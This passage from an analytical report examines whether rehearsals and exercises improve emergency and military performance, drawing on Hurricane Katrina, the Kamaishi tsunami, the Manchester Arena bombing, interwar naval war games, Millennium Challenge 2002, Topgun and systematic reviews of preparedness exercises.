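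At noon on Saturday, the mayor asked his staff for a mandatory evacuation order. New Orleans had never issued one and had no draft, so officials spent most of a day deciding questions such as whether to exempt hotels. More than 70,000 people stayed in the city. On Sunday, city buses took some of them, but only to the Superdome, a sports stadium the city had opened as a last-resort shelter.

Better planning would not have moved everybody. New Orleans's homeland security director claimed that most of those who stayed had chosen to, and some older residents had sat out bad hurricanes before. But neighbouring Plaquemines Parish ordered people to leave on Saturday morning and sent deputies door to door on Sunday. Its sheriff told the House committee that 97 or 98% of residents had left and only three people had died, according to the evacuation chapter of *A Failure of Initiative*. Plaquemines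 is small and its residents knew how exposed they were, so New Orleans could hardly have matched that evacuation rate, but it could probably have got more people out than it did.

### The half-finished rescue plan

Results were mixed on the topics that Pam did cover. Participants had planned for rescue crews to drop people off on the nearest dry ground and for others to take them from there to temporary medical centres. The crews did this and saved thousands of people. But the onward transport was missing, which anyone who had followed the July workshop could have predicted. Many of the people rescued spent days on what were effectively islands, without food or water.

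The medical centres themselves were more successful. Planners had refined the idea at another workshop on 23 and 24 August, less than a week before the storm, and doctors used it when the hospitals were full. This is a clear case of a rehearsal helping, though the planners never worked out how to get patients out of flooded hospitals.

Participants also disagreed about who had agreed to do what. The emergency director of Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans, thought the Pam documents set out what FEMA had to do. He expected its lorries within two or three days, but told the House committee that substantial help took 11 days to arrive. The head of the company that ran the exercise said the document was only a guide, which state and local officials were supposed to turn into detailed plans. A FEMA official complained that Louisiana had made progress on just one of the six areas it was meant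 to develop. An exercise is supposed to clear up this kind of confusion, but Pam seems to have left people more confident that somebody else would act.

The company's head also said that Pam had helped to save lives. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but FEMA's former director of response agreed that things would have gone even worse without it. The medical centres make that believable, though nobody has estimated how many lives Pam may have saved.

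Like Britain's flu exercise, Pam started from the assumption that the worst had already happened. The House committee asked whether a plan that "results in 60,000 deaths" could be acceptable at all. Officials knew that the levees were not built for the most severe hurricanes, and no evacuation exercise could have fully made up for levee failures. According to a newspaper analysis that the committee cited, searchers recovered at least 588 bodies in areas that engineers say would have stayed largely dry if the levees had held.

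### Kamaishi's schoolchildren

On 11 March 2011, a huge earthquake off the north-east coast of Japan caused a tsunami that killed more than 1,000 people in Kamaishi, a city of about 40,000. Only five of the city's roughly 2,900 schoolchildren were among the dead. Newspapers called the children's survival the "Miracle of Kamaishi".

The usual explanation is the city's disaster lessons. Toshitaka Katada, a professor of disaster prevention, had worked with Kamaishi's teachers since 2004. According to the Consulate-General of Japan in Atlanta's *Disaster Management Education in Kamaishi*, the teachers finished a manual in March 2010 and used it in all 14 of the city's primary and junior high schools. Pupils got about ten hours of lessons a year. Katada wrote in the magazine Wedge that schools also held drills as pupils went home, in which outdoor loudspeakers broadcast earthquake warnings and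 residents helped the children to safety.

He taught three principles: don't trust your assumptions, do the best you can in the situation, and be the first to evacuate. By assumptions, he largely meant hazard maps, which show how far officials expect a tsunami to reach. The maps are based on past tsunamis, and the next one may be bigger, as it was in 2011. *Knowledge Note 2-6*, published by GFDRR, a disaster-reduction programme at the World Bank, lists maps and warnings that underestimated the wave among the reasons so many people died.

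The most famous escape was in Unosumai, a district in the north of the city, where a junior high school and a primary school stood side by side. The maps showed both as safe. After the earthquake, the older pupils ran for the hills, shouting that a tsunami was coming. The primary school had gathered its pupils on the third floor, but they came down and joined the others. According to the Government of Japan (2020), about 570 children ran 1.6 kilometres in half an hour, and the tsunami destroyed both schools.

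Comparing the children with the rest of the city overstates how much the lessons helped. The earthquake came on a Friday afternoon, when most children were in their teachers' care. Adults were scattered around the city, and many of the dead were too old to run. Children elsewhere on the coast are a fairer comparison. In *Ghosts of the Tsunami* (2017), the journalist Richard Lloyd Parry reports that only 75 children in the whole disaster died while in their teachers' care. Almost every school on the coast therefore got its pupils to safety, and most did so without Katada's lessons.

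That doesn't make the lessons useless, because the two Unosumai schools were in an unusually dangerous position. Staff who relied on the map would have had good reason to keep everyone upstairs, and the primary school had started doing this. If the older pupils hadn't run past, it might have lost most of its children. The third principle seems to have mattered most. People wait to see what others do, so a few who run early can get many others to run, including some whose drill has sent them to the wrong place.

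Much of this evidence comes from people involved in the programme. The main scholarly account, *The School Education to Improve the Disaster Response Capacity* (Katada and Kanai, 2016), credits the lessons. Katada was uneasy about the word "miracle" because five children had died, according to the Government of Japan's *Lessons from Disasters*. Research on drills more generally was thin for years. *Effect of tsunami drill experience on evacuation behavior* (Nakamura, Yi and colleagues, 2018) reported that still nobody had investigated how well tsunami drills guide what people do.

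### Okawa and the Unosumai centre

Of those 75 children, 74 were from Okawa Elementary School, which stood beside a river in the city of Ishinomaki, nearly four kilometres from the sea. The school's hazard map also showed it as safe. After the earthquake, the teachers led the children into the playground and kept them there for most of the 50 minutes before the wave came, although there was a hill directly behind the school. When they moved, they headed for a slightly higher spot beside the river, and the tsunami hit them on the way. Ten of the 11 teachers there died too.

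Okawa's emergency manual told staff to take the children to vacant land or a park nearby in a tsunami, but didn't name one. The head teacher was away that day, so the other staff had to choose a destination while the aftershocks continued and parents arrived to collect their children. In 2018, the Sendai High Court held the local authorities liable because the school and the education board had failed to correct the manual before the disaster. Japan's Supreme Court let the ruling stand the following year.

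The teachers at Okawa had enough time to reach a safe place within a few minutes' walk, but nobody had decided in advance to go there, although someone could have done so at any time in the previous year. The Kamaishi pupils had already learned to run uphill without waiting for confirmation that a wave was coming. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm similarly settles in advance what to do while people are still unsure.

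Drills can also make things worse. The Unosumai District Disaster Prevention Centre was a new two-storey building a few minutes from the two schools. It was on low ground, and the city didn't designate it as a refuge from tsunamis. It was meant for people who needed somewhere to stay afterwards. But the designated refuges were further away and uphill, which put off older residents, so organisers let people gather at the centre during tsunami drills to raise turnout. The last of these drills was on 3 March 2011, eight days before the real tsunami. On 11 March, residents went where they had practised going, and the water rose almost to the ceiling of the upper floor. The city later estimated that more than 160 people had died there.

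Those drills succeeded by the usual measures, since more people came and they reached the meeting place quickly. But by changing the drill to suit the participants, the organisers ended up teaching them something dangerous. Residents learned to go to a particular place, without learning to keep checking whether it was high enough, as the children had. The building's name probably reinforced the mistake. If the drill had led uphill, almost nobody in Unosumai would have been safer without it, so this is quite a strong argument about what to practise.

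### The Manchester Arena bombing

On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the foyer of the Manchester Arena as a concert was ending. Health staff and emergency services in the city had both taken part in exercises beforehand, with very different results.

Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, asked health staff who had responded to the bombing about their earlier exercises. Those who had taken part in one reported feeling better prepared. This evidence is useful because it comes from a real emergency, but it is about how staff felt, and the study couldn't show whether their patients did better. Staff who volunteer for exercises may also be more experienced or more interested in emergencies to begin with.

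Many British hospitals rehearse with the Emergo Train System, in which staff move paper casualties around whiteboards that represent the incident scene and the hospital's departments. Another study, *What components of emergency preparedness exercises improve healthcare practitioners' emergency response learning?*, found that staff felt more confident and better prepared after such an exercise. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS) for healthcare providers*, concluded that what staff learned made a significant difference in a real emergency. Several of these researchers work for the UK Health Security Agency, and Skryabina worked on both the review and the Manchester study, so their conclusions are not entirely independent.

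The public inquiry into the bombing, chaired by John Saunders, was much harsher about the emergency services in its November 2022 findings. Only three paramedics entered the foyer while casualties were still there. Fire crews took more than two hours to reach the arena, even though the nearest station was about half a mile away. The three services never properly set up a joint command, which was the whole purpose of the national principles they had trained in.

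Much of this happened because one person had too much to do. In the first stage of an attack, Greater Manchester Police relied on its force duty officer, an inspector in the control room, to direct officers, declare the right emergency plan and keep the other services informed. On the night, he declared Operation Plato, the plan for an armed attacker on the move, but didn't tell the ambulance and fire services. A senior fire officer who feared there was a gunman couldn't get through to him and sent the crews to a station further away.

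The police already knew from earlier exercises that the force duty officer would have too much to do. One of these was Winchester Accord, a large rehearsal in May 2016 of a terrorist attack at a Manchester shopping centre. The force then had a year to reassign some of the officer's tasks but did not do so effectively. The lessons of Exercise Cygnus were not acted on effectively either, but this problem would have been far cheaper to fix, because the police mainly needed more people in the control room and fewer tasks for the duty officer.

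The two sets of findings are compatible. Hospital staff treat injured people every day, so an exercise teaches them to do a familiar job faster and with more patients. The emergency services had to run a joint operation with poor information, which they rarely do outside exercises. Occasional practice had shown them where such an operation would fail but had not made them good at running one.

Most of the people who died had injuries too severe for better preparation to have saved them. Saunders concluded that John Atkinson would probably have survived with better care, and that there was a remote possibility that eight-year-old Saffie-Rose Roussos could have too. Hundreds of others were injured, and some waited a long time in the foyer for help.

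### What a dollar of preparedness buys

We can't learn how much preparation helps on average from a handful of famous disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tried to estimate this for the United States by comparing federal spending on natural disaster preparation in about 3,100 counties from 1985 to 2004 with later damage to property and crops. Most of the money went to measures such as flood control, erosion barriers, and training for firefighters and emergency managers.

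Counties that flood often also spend more on flood control, so simply comparing counties would make the spending look useless. Healy and Malhotra therefore compared each county with itself at different times and removed the effect of nationwide changes. They also controlled for past damage, because counties tend to spend more after a terrible year, and the next year is usually milder whether or not anybody prepares.

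They found that 1% more spending over two four-year election cycles went with about 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. That sounds tiny, but the damage was far larger than the spending. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, while spending over two cycles averaged $670 million. The saving per dollar was therefore:

(0.00105 × $47 billion) ÷ (0.01 × $670 million) ≈ $7.37

Flood defences last longer than four years, so Healy and Malhotra added up the savings in later cycles. They assumed 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear, which together divide the value of the saving by about 1.47 with each cycle:

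$7.37 ÷ 1.47 + $7.37 ÷ 1.47² + $7.37 ÷ 1.47³ + … ≈ $15

The $15 is an average over projects that the government chose to fund, though people often quote it as the return on preparedness in general. Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project on the list would probably save less. The conversion into dollars is also rough, because their calculation used the logarithm of one dollar plus spending per person. Where a county spends only a dollar per person, a 1% increase in spending raises that logarithm by about half as much as the conversion assumes, so the saving would be smaller.

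The study's more serious limitation for judging drills is that it measured damage to property and crops. It found no detectable effect from spending meant to improve the response, such as training, but the uncertainty was wide enough to include a benefit as large as that of the other spending, or some harm. Damage is the wrong test for a drill anyway, because evacuating people doesn't protect their houses. Louisiana's traffic plan would have shown no benefit by this measure.

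Later studies found smaller returns. Petkov's *Public Investment in Hazard Mitigation* (2021) studied 904 coastal counties from 2000 to 2020. He matched counties that had similar wealth, population and weather risk but had spent different amounts, and built his own damage figures from insurance claims, disaster loans and inspections. The database that Healy and Malhotra used often divides a storm's damage equally among all the counties in a region. They reallocated the damage by population, but that still can't show which county the storm hit.

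| Study | Spending | Period over which damage fell | Saving per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healy and Malhotra | Federal, all types of natural disaster | Four years | $7.37 |
| Healy and Malhotra | The same | All future years | About $15 |
| Petkov | Federal and county, storms and floods | Five years | $1.13 |
| Petkov | The same | 20 years | Nearly $3 |

Petkov's figures may be too low, because his county spending comes from a budget category that includes irrigation and geological surveys, which aren't meant to reduce hurricane damage. When he split his results by type of county and source of money, savings reached $57 per dollar spent for federal projects in high-risk counties, so either the savings vary widely or his estimates are very noisy. He also cites two other studies of American counties, which found savings of $1.15 and $1.80, but these counted damage in a single year and so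 aren't directly comparable.

The lower of those two figures comes from *The effects of adaptation measures on hurricane induced property losses*, by Davlasheridze, Fisher-Vanden and Klaiber. They found that 1% more spending before hurricanes reduced damage by 0.21%, while 1% more spending on recovery afterwards reduced it by 0.12%. Healy and Malhotra had found no clear effect of relief money on later damage. The newer result for recovery spending is plausible, because rebuilding can make a town safer if people rebuild differently.

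Engineers often get higher estimates by adding up the losses that each project should prevent. One such analysis, by the research organisation Pew and reported in Scientific American, put the return on federal flood projects at $6.55 per dollar spent. These estimates assume that the projects work as designed, which studies of actual damage try to check.

Preparing for natural disasters probably pays for itself, but a cautious estimate is that each dollar spent saves a few dollars rather than 15. Almost all of this evidence is about building safeguards, so it supports putting protections in place early. The value of rehearsing a response has to be judged from cases like Kamaishi and Katrina.

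### Why some preparation worked

In the cases that went well, people had changed the planned response before the emergency. Louisiana changed the order in which parishes would evacuate, and teachers in Kamaishi changed what children would do in an earthquake. The weakness of Manchester's force duty officer role and the need for buses in New Orleans were at least as well known, but they were listed rather than fixed.

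Real failures seem better than exercises at getting people to make such changes. After Ivan killed people and embarrassed Louisiana's leaders, the state had a new plan within about seven months. South Korea reacted similarly to MERS. But failures don't reliably lead to plans that work. Hurricane Georges had exposed the same evacuation problems in 1998, and the contraflow plan that Louisiana wrote in response failed during Ivan.

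It also helps if people can act without waiting for anyone else. A child in Unosumai only had to run, while a New Orleans resident without a car needed a bus, a driver, a shelter outside the city and an official willing to give the order early enough. If any of these was missing, she could end up stranded on a roof. Complicated preparations can still work, as the contraflow plan did even though it depended on many organisations, including another state's police. But they need somebody with the authority to make everyone else finish their part. Louisiana's governor had that authority, but the city's health director did not.

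Healy and Malhotra also found that politicians have little reason to provide that authority. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, with about one extra vote for every $27,000 spent, but not for preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

The Hurricane Pam exercise was neglected in the same way. Organisers had planned a follow-up session for September 2004, but postponed it because FEMA couldn't find $15,000 for participants' travel. By the time Katrina struck, FEMA had committed more than $1.5 million to the project. The Senate committee thought Louisiana should have considered paying the $15,000 itself. The workshop on buses took place ten months later, a month before the storm.

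## Did war games and realistic training improve performance in war?

Armed forces spend most of peacetime preparing for a war that may never happen, so they rehearse far more than hospitals or police forces do. They rehearse in two ways that are easy to confuse. In a war game, players make decisions for opposing sides, and umpires or a computer work out the results. The players may notice a problem in time to change their plans, but they don't improve practical skills such as shooting. In realistic training, people practise their jobs against a difficult opponent and then review their mistakes, so that they will fight better.

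### Planning the war against Japan

Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College played many war games that simulated a conflict with Japan. Each year's games ended with a month-long "Big Game", usually based on War Plan Orange, the navy's plan for such a conflict. In *Winning a Future War*, Friedman (2018) argues that these games made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to the navy's shift from a fleet built around battleships to one built around aircraft carriers.

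His clearest example, from an essay for the Hoover Institution, is the Big Game of 1933. An evaluator's comments on it led the Chief of Naval Operations, the navy's senior officer, to revise the plan for a Pacific war. Earlier versions had sent the fleet more or less straight to the Philippines. The new one was much closer to the slow advance from island to island that the navy carried out from 1943 to 1945.

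Both sides in the games had aircraft, so officers who had spent their careers on ships other than carriers learned what aircraft could do. William Halsey arrived as a destroyer specialist and left wanting aviation training, and he later commanded carriers in the Pacific. Another Hoover Institution essay argues that the college's main influence was on the officers who played the games, because traditional officers often ignored the results. Despite the college's success in 1933, the navy soon moved it out of the Chief of Naval Operations' office and stopped asking its advice on new warships.

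A board game can only be as accurate as its rules, so the navy held the Fleet Problems, a series of large exercises at sea between 1923 and 1940, to find out what real ships and aircraft could do. In 1929, the carrier *Saratoga* left the main fleet and launched a surprise raid on the Panama Canal, which the umpires judged a success. The navy ran the games and the Fleet Problems at the same time for most of this period, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

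The games' most famous endorsement came from Chester Nimitz, who had studied at the college in 1922–23 and commanded the Pacific Fleet during the war. He told students there in 1960 that so many people had played out the war in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise", except for the kamikaze attacks. Sea History (2020) notes that he was playing to his audience. The remark can't be literally true, because he got his command after the attack on Pearl Harbor had taken the navy by surprise. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Recapturing the Interwar Navy's Strategic Magic*, War Plan Orange had assumed that Japan would start the war without warning, but the fleet was still unready when the attack came. The same essay lists carrier task forces and unrestricted submarine warfare among the major differences between the plan and the war.

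If people play enough war games, some of the games will resemble whatever happens later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each game has a 1% chance of closely matching a real battle. After 300 games, the chance of at least one match is 95%, even if none of the players had any skill at prediction. The games can still help, because an officer who has already thought about a situation will probably handle it better, which is roughly what Eisenhower said about planning. Nimitz's remark is evidence that a very good commander found the games useful, but we can't tell from it whether he would have done worse without them.

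Comparisons with other navies give mixed evidence that the games helped. Friedman points out that students at Britain's naval college in the 1930s heard a single lecture on naval aviation and played one game, and that the Royal Navy's wartime record in the air was generally unimpressive. But the Royal Air Force controlled Britain's naval aircraft for most of the period between the wars, which may explain that record better than the students' training does. Japanese officers had played war games since the nineteenth century and credited the games with their success against Russia in 1904–05. CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* describes their later games as more deterministic and says officers used the results as evidence. Both sides in the Pacific had gamed the war, so gaming alone can't explain who won. American shipyards also built far more carriers than Japan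 could.

### The game before Midway

Japan's best-known war game took place aboard the battleship *Yamato* from 1 to 4 May 1942, a month before Japan lost four carriers at the Battle of Midway. In the usual story, the game predicted the disaster and the people in charge refused to heed it. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) blames umpires who cancelled the sinking of several carriers because they didn't want to offend their superiors. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*, the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Nimitz later did, and the umpire ruled it impossible.

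Rob Doane, a museum curator, checked the story in the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021). In the version he examined, American bombers based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers, and an umpire's dice gave them nine hits, enough to sink two ships. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, who was running the game, reduced the hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*. The *Kaga* stayed sunk but reappeared in a later game about Fiji and New Caledonia.

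Ugaki had a good reason to overrule the dice. In the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs at the Japanese carriers and didn't hit any ships. Dive bombers from the American carriers did the damage. The story also depends on one witness, Fuchida Mitsuo, an airman whose other claims about the war have often turned out to be false.

*Kaga*'s return also has a plausible explanation. A reader's comment on *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a post on a naval gaming blog, cites the historian Alan Zimm's argument that the later game rehearsed an operation that needed the ship. The post says that the Midway game led to a precaution: Admiral Nagumo, who commanded the carriers, was ordered to keep half his torpedo bombers armed against ships in case American carriers appeared unexpectedly. On the morning of the battle, he told his crews to rearm those aircraft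 to bomb Midway, shortly before a scout plane reported American ships. If so, the game led to a sensible order, which Nagumo set aside under pressure.

The exercise was still not a good game. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, whose history of the battle corrects many myths about it, call the exercise "four days of scripted silliness". Fuchida recalled that few of the players had time to study the plan they were rehearsing. But the exercise is poor evidence for the lesson people usually draw from it.

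### Millennium Challenge 2002

A similar dispute in the United States is much better documented. In July and August 2002, the American military held Millennium Challenge, an exercise that combined computer simulation with live troops. It involved more than 13,500 people at 25 locations, according to the U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, and cost $250 million. The command wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", a concept that relied on superior information to defeat an enemy quickly. The scenario was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007.

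Paul Van Riper, a Marine general, led the opposing force. He described the exercise in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. Van Riper knew the Americans could intercept his communications, so he sent his most sensitive messages by courier and had his control towers signal to aircraft with flashing lights. When he received an ultimatum and saw American ships gathering in the Gulf, he attacked first.

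Van Riper's force defeated the American battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability Low Tech Warfare* (2024). Van Riper wrote that the main blow was a coordinated attack with missiles, ships and aircraft. He said his small boats, fishing fleet and captured freighters had minimal effects, although accounts of the exercise tend to emphasize improvised weapons such as commercial ships.

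The controllers then ruled that only four American ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. A retired officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare had assessed the losses as much heavier. A fault in the simulation had prevented the American ships from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft, and this explained part of Van Riper's success. But when the officer removed every hit from those missiles, the total fell by only one ship. According to Van Riper, the controllers had worked backwards from the smallest number of ships the American side needed to carry on.

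There was a case for continuing the exercise, since thousands of people had come to train and live troops had landings and parachute drops on a fixed schedule. If the controllers had restored the fleet and let Van Riper try again, everyone might have learned more from a second battle than from going home. But from 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders directly to his staff. Controllers told the staff to switch on air-defence radars and absorb the expected American strikes. The controllers also refused to let Van Riper use chemical weapons, and later scripted the surrender of two islands because the Americans couldn't assemble enough force to attack all four.

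Van Riper concluded that the exercise might have been useful as training but couldn't show that the concept worked. He had reason to be annoyed, and his report gives one side of an argument, but it quotes the controllers' own messages at length, and they support him on the main point. Joint Forces Command nevertheless called the exercise the most extensive and realistic assessment of its concepts so far.

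Restoring a sunken ship in a war game can be legitimate. An umpire may have good grounds to reject an unlikely result, and a trainer may need the ship again the next day. It becomes a problem when the organisation then uses the altered result as evidence that its plan works, or never finds out why the ship sank. Van Riper's report did lead to internal warnings in the American military about low-tech attacks, but it is much harder to tell whether anybody fought better as a result.

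### Topgun and the air war over Vietnam

Air combat over North Vietnam gives us wartime results to compare. American pilots fought Soviet-built MiG fighters from 1965 to 1968 and again in 1972, after a long halt in US bombing. During the halt, the US Navy overhauled its training but the Air Force did not.

The usual measure of air combat performance is the kill ratio, the number of enemy aircraft shot down for each one lost. From 1965 to 1968, the two services shot down 118 MiGs and lost 55 aircraft, a ratio of 2.1 to 1. That was far worse than in Korea (Angevine 2020, *Adapting to Disruption*). In 1968, the head of the Navy asked Captain Frank Ault to find out why and recommend changes that would triple the Navy's performance.

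Some of the trouble was technical. Prewar tests had predicted that the radar-guided Sparrow missile would hit 71% of the time, but in the first years of combat fewer than 9% of Sparrows brought down an aircraft. The testers had mostly fired carefully maintained missiles at drones that flew high and didn't manoeuvre, and had blamed failures on poor maintenance or a badly run test. Ault's report, completed within months, dealt extensively with missiles. It also found that the crews of the Navy's F-4 Phantom fighters had little training in fighting other aircraft, and recommended setting up a school.

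The Navy opened a school for fighter pilots in California, soon known as Topgun, and the first class graduated in April 1969. The instructors were experienced combat pilots. Students practised against aircraft that resembled the small, agile MiGs, and learned to rely on the heat-seeking Sidewinder missile instead of the Sparrow. They then went back to their squadrons and taught the other pilots. More than 200 had done so by mid-1972.

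The Air Force put its effort into technology. Its pilots still trained against aircraft like their own, with strict limits on manoeuvring. This was understandable because realistic training would have meant more crashes, and the service had cut its annual aircraft losses from 824 in 1951 to 262 by 1965.

| Service and period | MiGs shot down | Aircraft lost | Kill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, October 1967 to October 1968 | 9 | 6 | 1.5 to 1 |
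| Navy F-4 squadrons, January 1972 to January 1973 | 24 | 2 | 12 to 1 |
| Air Force, October 1967 to March 1968 | 27 | 24 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Air Force, January 1972 to January 1973 | 48 | 24 | 2 to 1 |

*Figures from Angevine.*

The first period was unusually bad for both services, so using it as the baseline exaggerates the improvement. The Navy's ratio over all the early years was about 2.5 to 1, according to a HistoryNet article on the Ault report. Even compared with that ratio, the Navy's performance improved almost fivefold, while the Air Force's hardly changed.

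The numbers are small, and two more losses would have halved the Navy's later ratio to 6 to 1. But if the Navy's true odds were still 2.5 to 1, it would lose about 29% of the fights in which somebody was shot down, and its chance of losing no more than two out of 26 would be about 1%. That calculation treats the fights as independent, which they weren't, since the Navy shot down eight MiGs on a single day, 10 May 1972. Still, luck is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

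### What else changed over Vietnam

William Sayers, a former military analyst, argued in a 2018 article on HistoryNet that Topgun gets far too much credit. The Navy attacked targets near the coast, where radar on its ships could warn pilots of approaching MiGs. The Air Force flew much of its route over land with little or no radar cover, and North Vietnamese controllers could guide a MiG-21 behind an American formation for a single supersonic pass. Dogfighting practice doesn't help a pilot who never sees his attacker, and the crews of 81% of the American aircraft lost in air combat noticed the attack too late or not at all.

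In August 1972, the Air Force opened Teaball, a centre in Thailand that combined radar with intercepted enemy communications and warned pilots by radio. The Air Force then shot down 26 MiGs and lost six aircraft, a ratio of 4.3 to 1. After its success on 10 May, the Navy shot down 11 and lost three, or 3.7 to 1. By Sayers's count, then, the services did about equally well once both had good warning. He counts losses differently from Angevine, so their figures don't match exactly.

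This is a serious objection to comparing the Navy with the Air Force, but it does less to explain why the Navy improved on its own record. The Navy was already operating from the Gulf of Tonkin in 1968 and had upgraded its ships' radar in early 1967, so something else must have changed by 1972.

Better missiles are the most plausible alternative explanation. The Navy's newest Sidewinder scored 23 kills in 50 firings, while an Air Force version introduced in 1972 scored four in 31 attempts. Part of that success probably came from training, since a good pilot fires from a better position, but nobody can say how much. The Navy also kept sending experienced pilots back to the war. The Air Force didn't want anybody to serve twice before everyone had served once, and the average experience of its fighter pilots in their type of aircraft fell from more than 500 hours to 240 by June 1968.

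Angevine weighs all this and still thinks training was the key difference. In interviews after the war, Air Force crews named the Navy's training as the main reason for its better kill ratio. That is only their opinion, but they had little reason to flatter the other service. Topgun probably made Navy pilots considerably better, though not by as much as the 12 to 1 ratio implies.

The Air Force eventually came to the same view. In October 1972 it formed a squadron to play the enemy, and in 1975 some of its officers proposed Red Flag, a series of large mock battles in Nevada. Research had found that most combat losses came in a pilot's first ten missions, so the organisers wanted to give pilots the equivalent of those missions in training.

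### The German army after Poland

Topgun began as a response to failure, but the German army looked just as hard for faults after a victory. It destroyed Poland's army of over a million men within weeks of invading in September 1939, yet the German high command thought its troops had fallen short of the expected standard.

Within a week of the end of the fighting in Poland in 1939, the German high command demanded reports from every unit (Murray, 2009). Officers complained that infantry stopped and fired when they should have kept moving, that reconnaissance was poor, and that front-line commanders exaggerated the enemy's strength. The criticism grew harsher at each higher level of command instead of being softened on the way up. The army had held similar reviews after occupying Austria and Czechoslovakia, and commanders seem not to have feared that honesty would hurt their careers.

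The high command then designed a training programme to correct the faults. It turned the army's weak "light divisions" into full armoured divisions and drew up 12-day courses for junior commanders. The 208th Infantry Division trained for up to 16 hours a day. In February 1940 it stopped its large exercises because new replacements weren't good enough, and went back to basics until they had caught up. Another division told instructors to ask themselves after every exercise whether the soldiers had learned anything.

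The German army attacked in the west in May 1940 and defeated France in six weeks. Murray credits the retraining with making German units much readier than their opponents. The French army had the same winter to prepare, and French observers had warned their superiors about what they saw in Poland, but the high command in Paris apparently put Germany's quick victory there down to Polish incompetence. The contrast suggests that the retraining helped, although France also lost because a risky German plan worked and its own commanders reacted slowly. Hitler had wanted to attack the previous autumn, and most of the retraining happened only because the weather delayed him.

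The review was also narrow. In *Learning under conditions of hierarchy and discipline*, Visser (2008) points out that the army improved how it carried out its doctrine without seriously questioning the doctrine or the values behind it. Strategy was largely outside its control, and its skill helped to prolong a war that Germany had already lost. The same army, though very good at learning from its mistakes, took part in war crimes and genocide.

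### Practice that most organisations can't get

The conditions that made this training effective are hard to reproduce elsewhere. Soldiers can train full-time in peacetime, while nurses and engineers have other work to do. Soldiers can also practise against a live opponent who is trying to beat them. Floods don't adapt to defences, so the organisers of a disaster exercise have to invent the surprises. And pilots can fight a mock battle, discuss it and try again the same day. By contrast, British officials rehearsed a flu pandemic for three days in Exercise Cygnus, then did not finish implementing most of its lessons.

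Visser thinks hospitals, fire services and prisons could still learn from the German case, because they too have hierarchies and face emergencies in which people may die. They would need superiors who treat a subordinate's mistake as something to learn from. Treating mistakes this way costs much less than a squadron of aircraft, but the Air Force's experience suggests it is difficult. Many of the generals responsible for its wartime training were still in senior posts after the war, and its officers didn't feel free to criticise that training openly until the late 1970s.

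AI companies have one of these advantages. They can hire people to attack their systems, or have a model do it, and can repeat the attack cheaply as often as they like. This helps improve the safeguards, but the staff who would have to respond to a real break-in get better only if they take part, and most of them are busy with product work.

### How much can famous cases show?

We hear about these cases because they make good stories. Midway and Millennium Challenge are famous because somebody seemed to throw out an unwelcome truth. Few people write about the many games in which an umpire was right to throw out a silly result. We also hear more about the one game that resembled a later battle than about those that didn't. We can therefore learn from famous games how gaming goes wrong, but not how often it helps.

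The same problem affects the German case, since plenty of armies have trained hard and lost. It affects Topgun less. Somebody may have picked Topgun because it succeeded, but its results can be compared with the Navy's earlier record and with the Air Force's record in the same war. Topgun is the best evidence here that realistic practice, followed by frank criticism, makes people better at a difficult task. Studies that measure the effect of after-action reviews across many teams don't rely on famous examples.

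The task in Vietnam was also unusually easy to train for. The Navy knew which aircraft its pilots would meet and could borrow similar ones to practise against. It had previously spent years preparing to shoot down slow Soviet bombers that never came, and was far less ready in 1965.

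## What do systematic studies say about exercises and reviews?

Systematic reviews partly avoid the problem with famous cases, because they collect every published study that meets criteria set in advance. Most research on emergency exercises comes from hospitals and public health agencies. It generally finds that exercises help, usually in the sense that participants felt better prepared or did better in a test soon afterwards. Very few researchers have managed to check what happened in a real emergency.

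*Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) shows how uneven the evidence is. The reviewers found 13 studies of tabletop exercises on treating large numbers of casualties before they reach hospital, and sorted them by what the researchers measured.

| What the study measured | Number of studies (out of 13) |
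|---|---|
| Participants' opinion of the exercise | 10 |
| What participants learned | 10 |
| How well they performed during the exercise | 8 |
| Whether they used what they learned afterwards | 2 |
| Whether the organisation or its results changed | 3 |

*Many studies measured more than one of these.*

Only one of the 13 studies, the study of health staff after the Manchester bombing, followed participants into a real emergency. The only randomised trial involved 83 paramedic students in Thailand and tested what they remembered a week later.

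### Confidence and knowledge

The broadest review, *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017), covers 86 studies, about three-quarters of them American. Straight after an exercise, participants knew more about emergency procedures, better understood their own role and their partners' roles, and felt more confident. The review could not establish whether these gains lasted or led to a better response.

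Confidence is the weakest of these measures, because people can become more confident without becoming more competent. For example, the Unosumai residents who had practised going to the wrong building presumably felt prepared.

Knowledge tests are more objective. *What a disaster* (2006) tested hospital staff before and after an exercise and some teaching. Staff knew little beforehand and improved significantly, but the researchers still considered the final scores too low. Only 54% of those surveyed thought the exercise had benefited them personally, but it led departments to upgrade their disaster plans, which may have mattered more.

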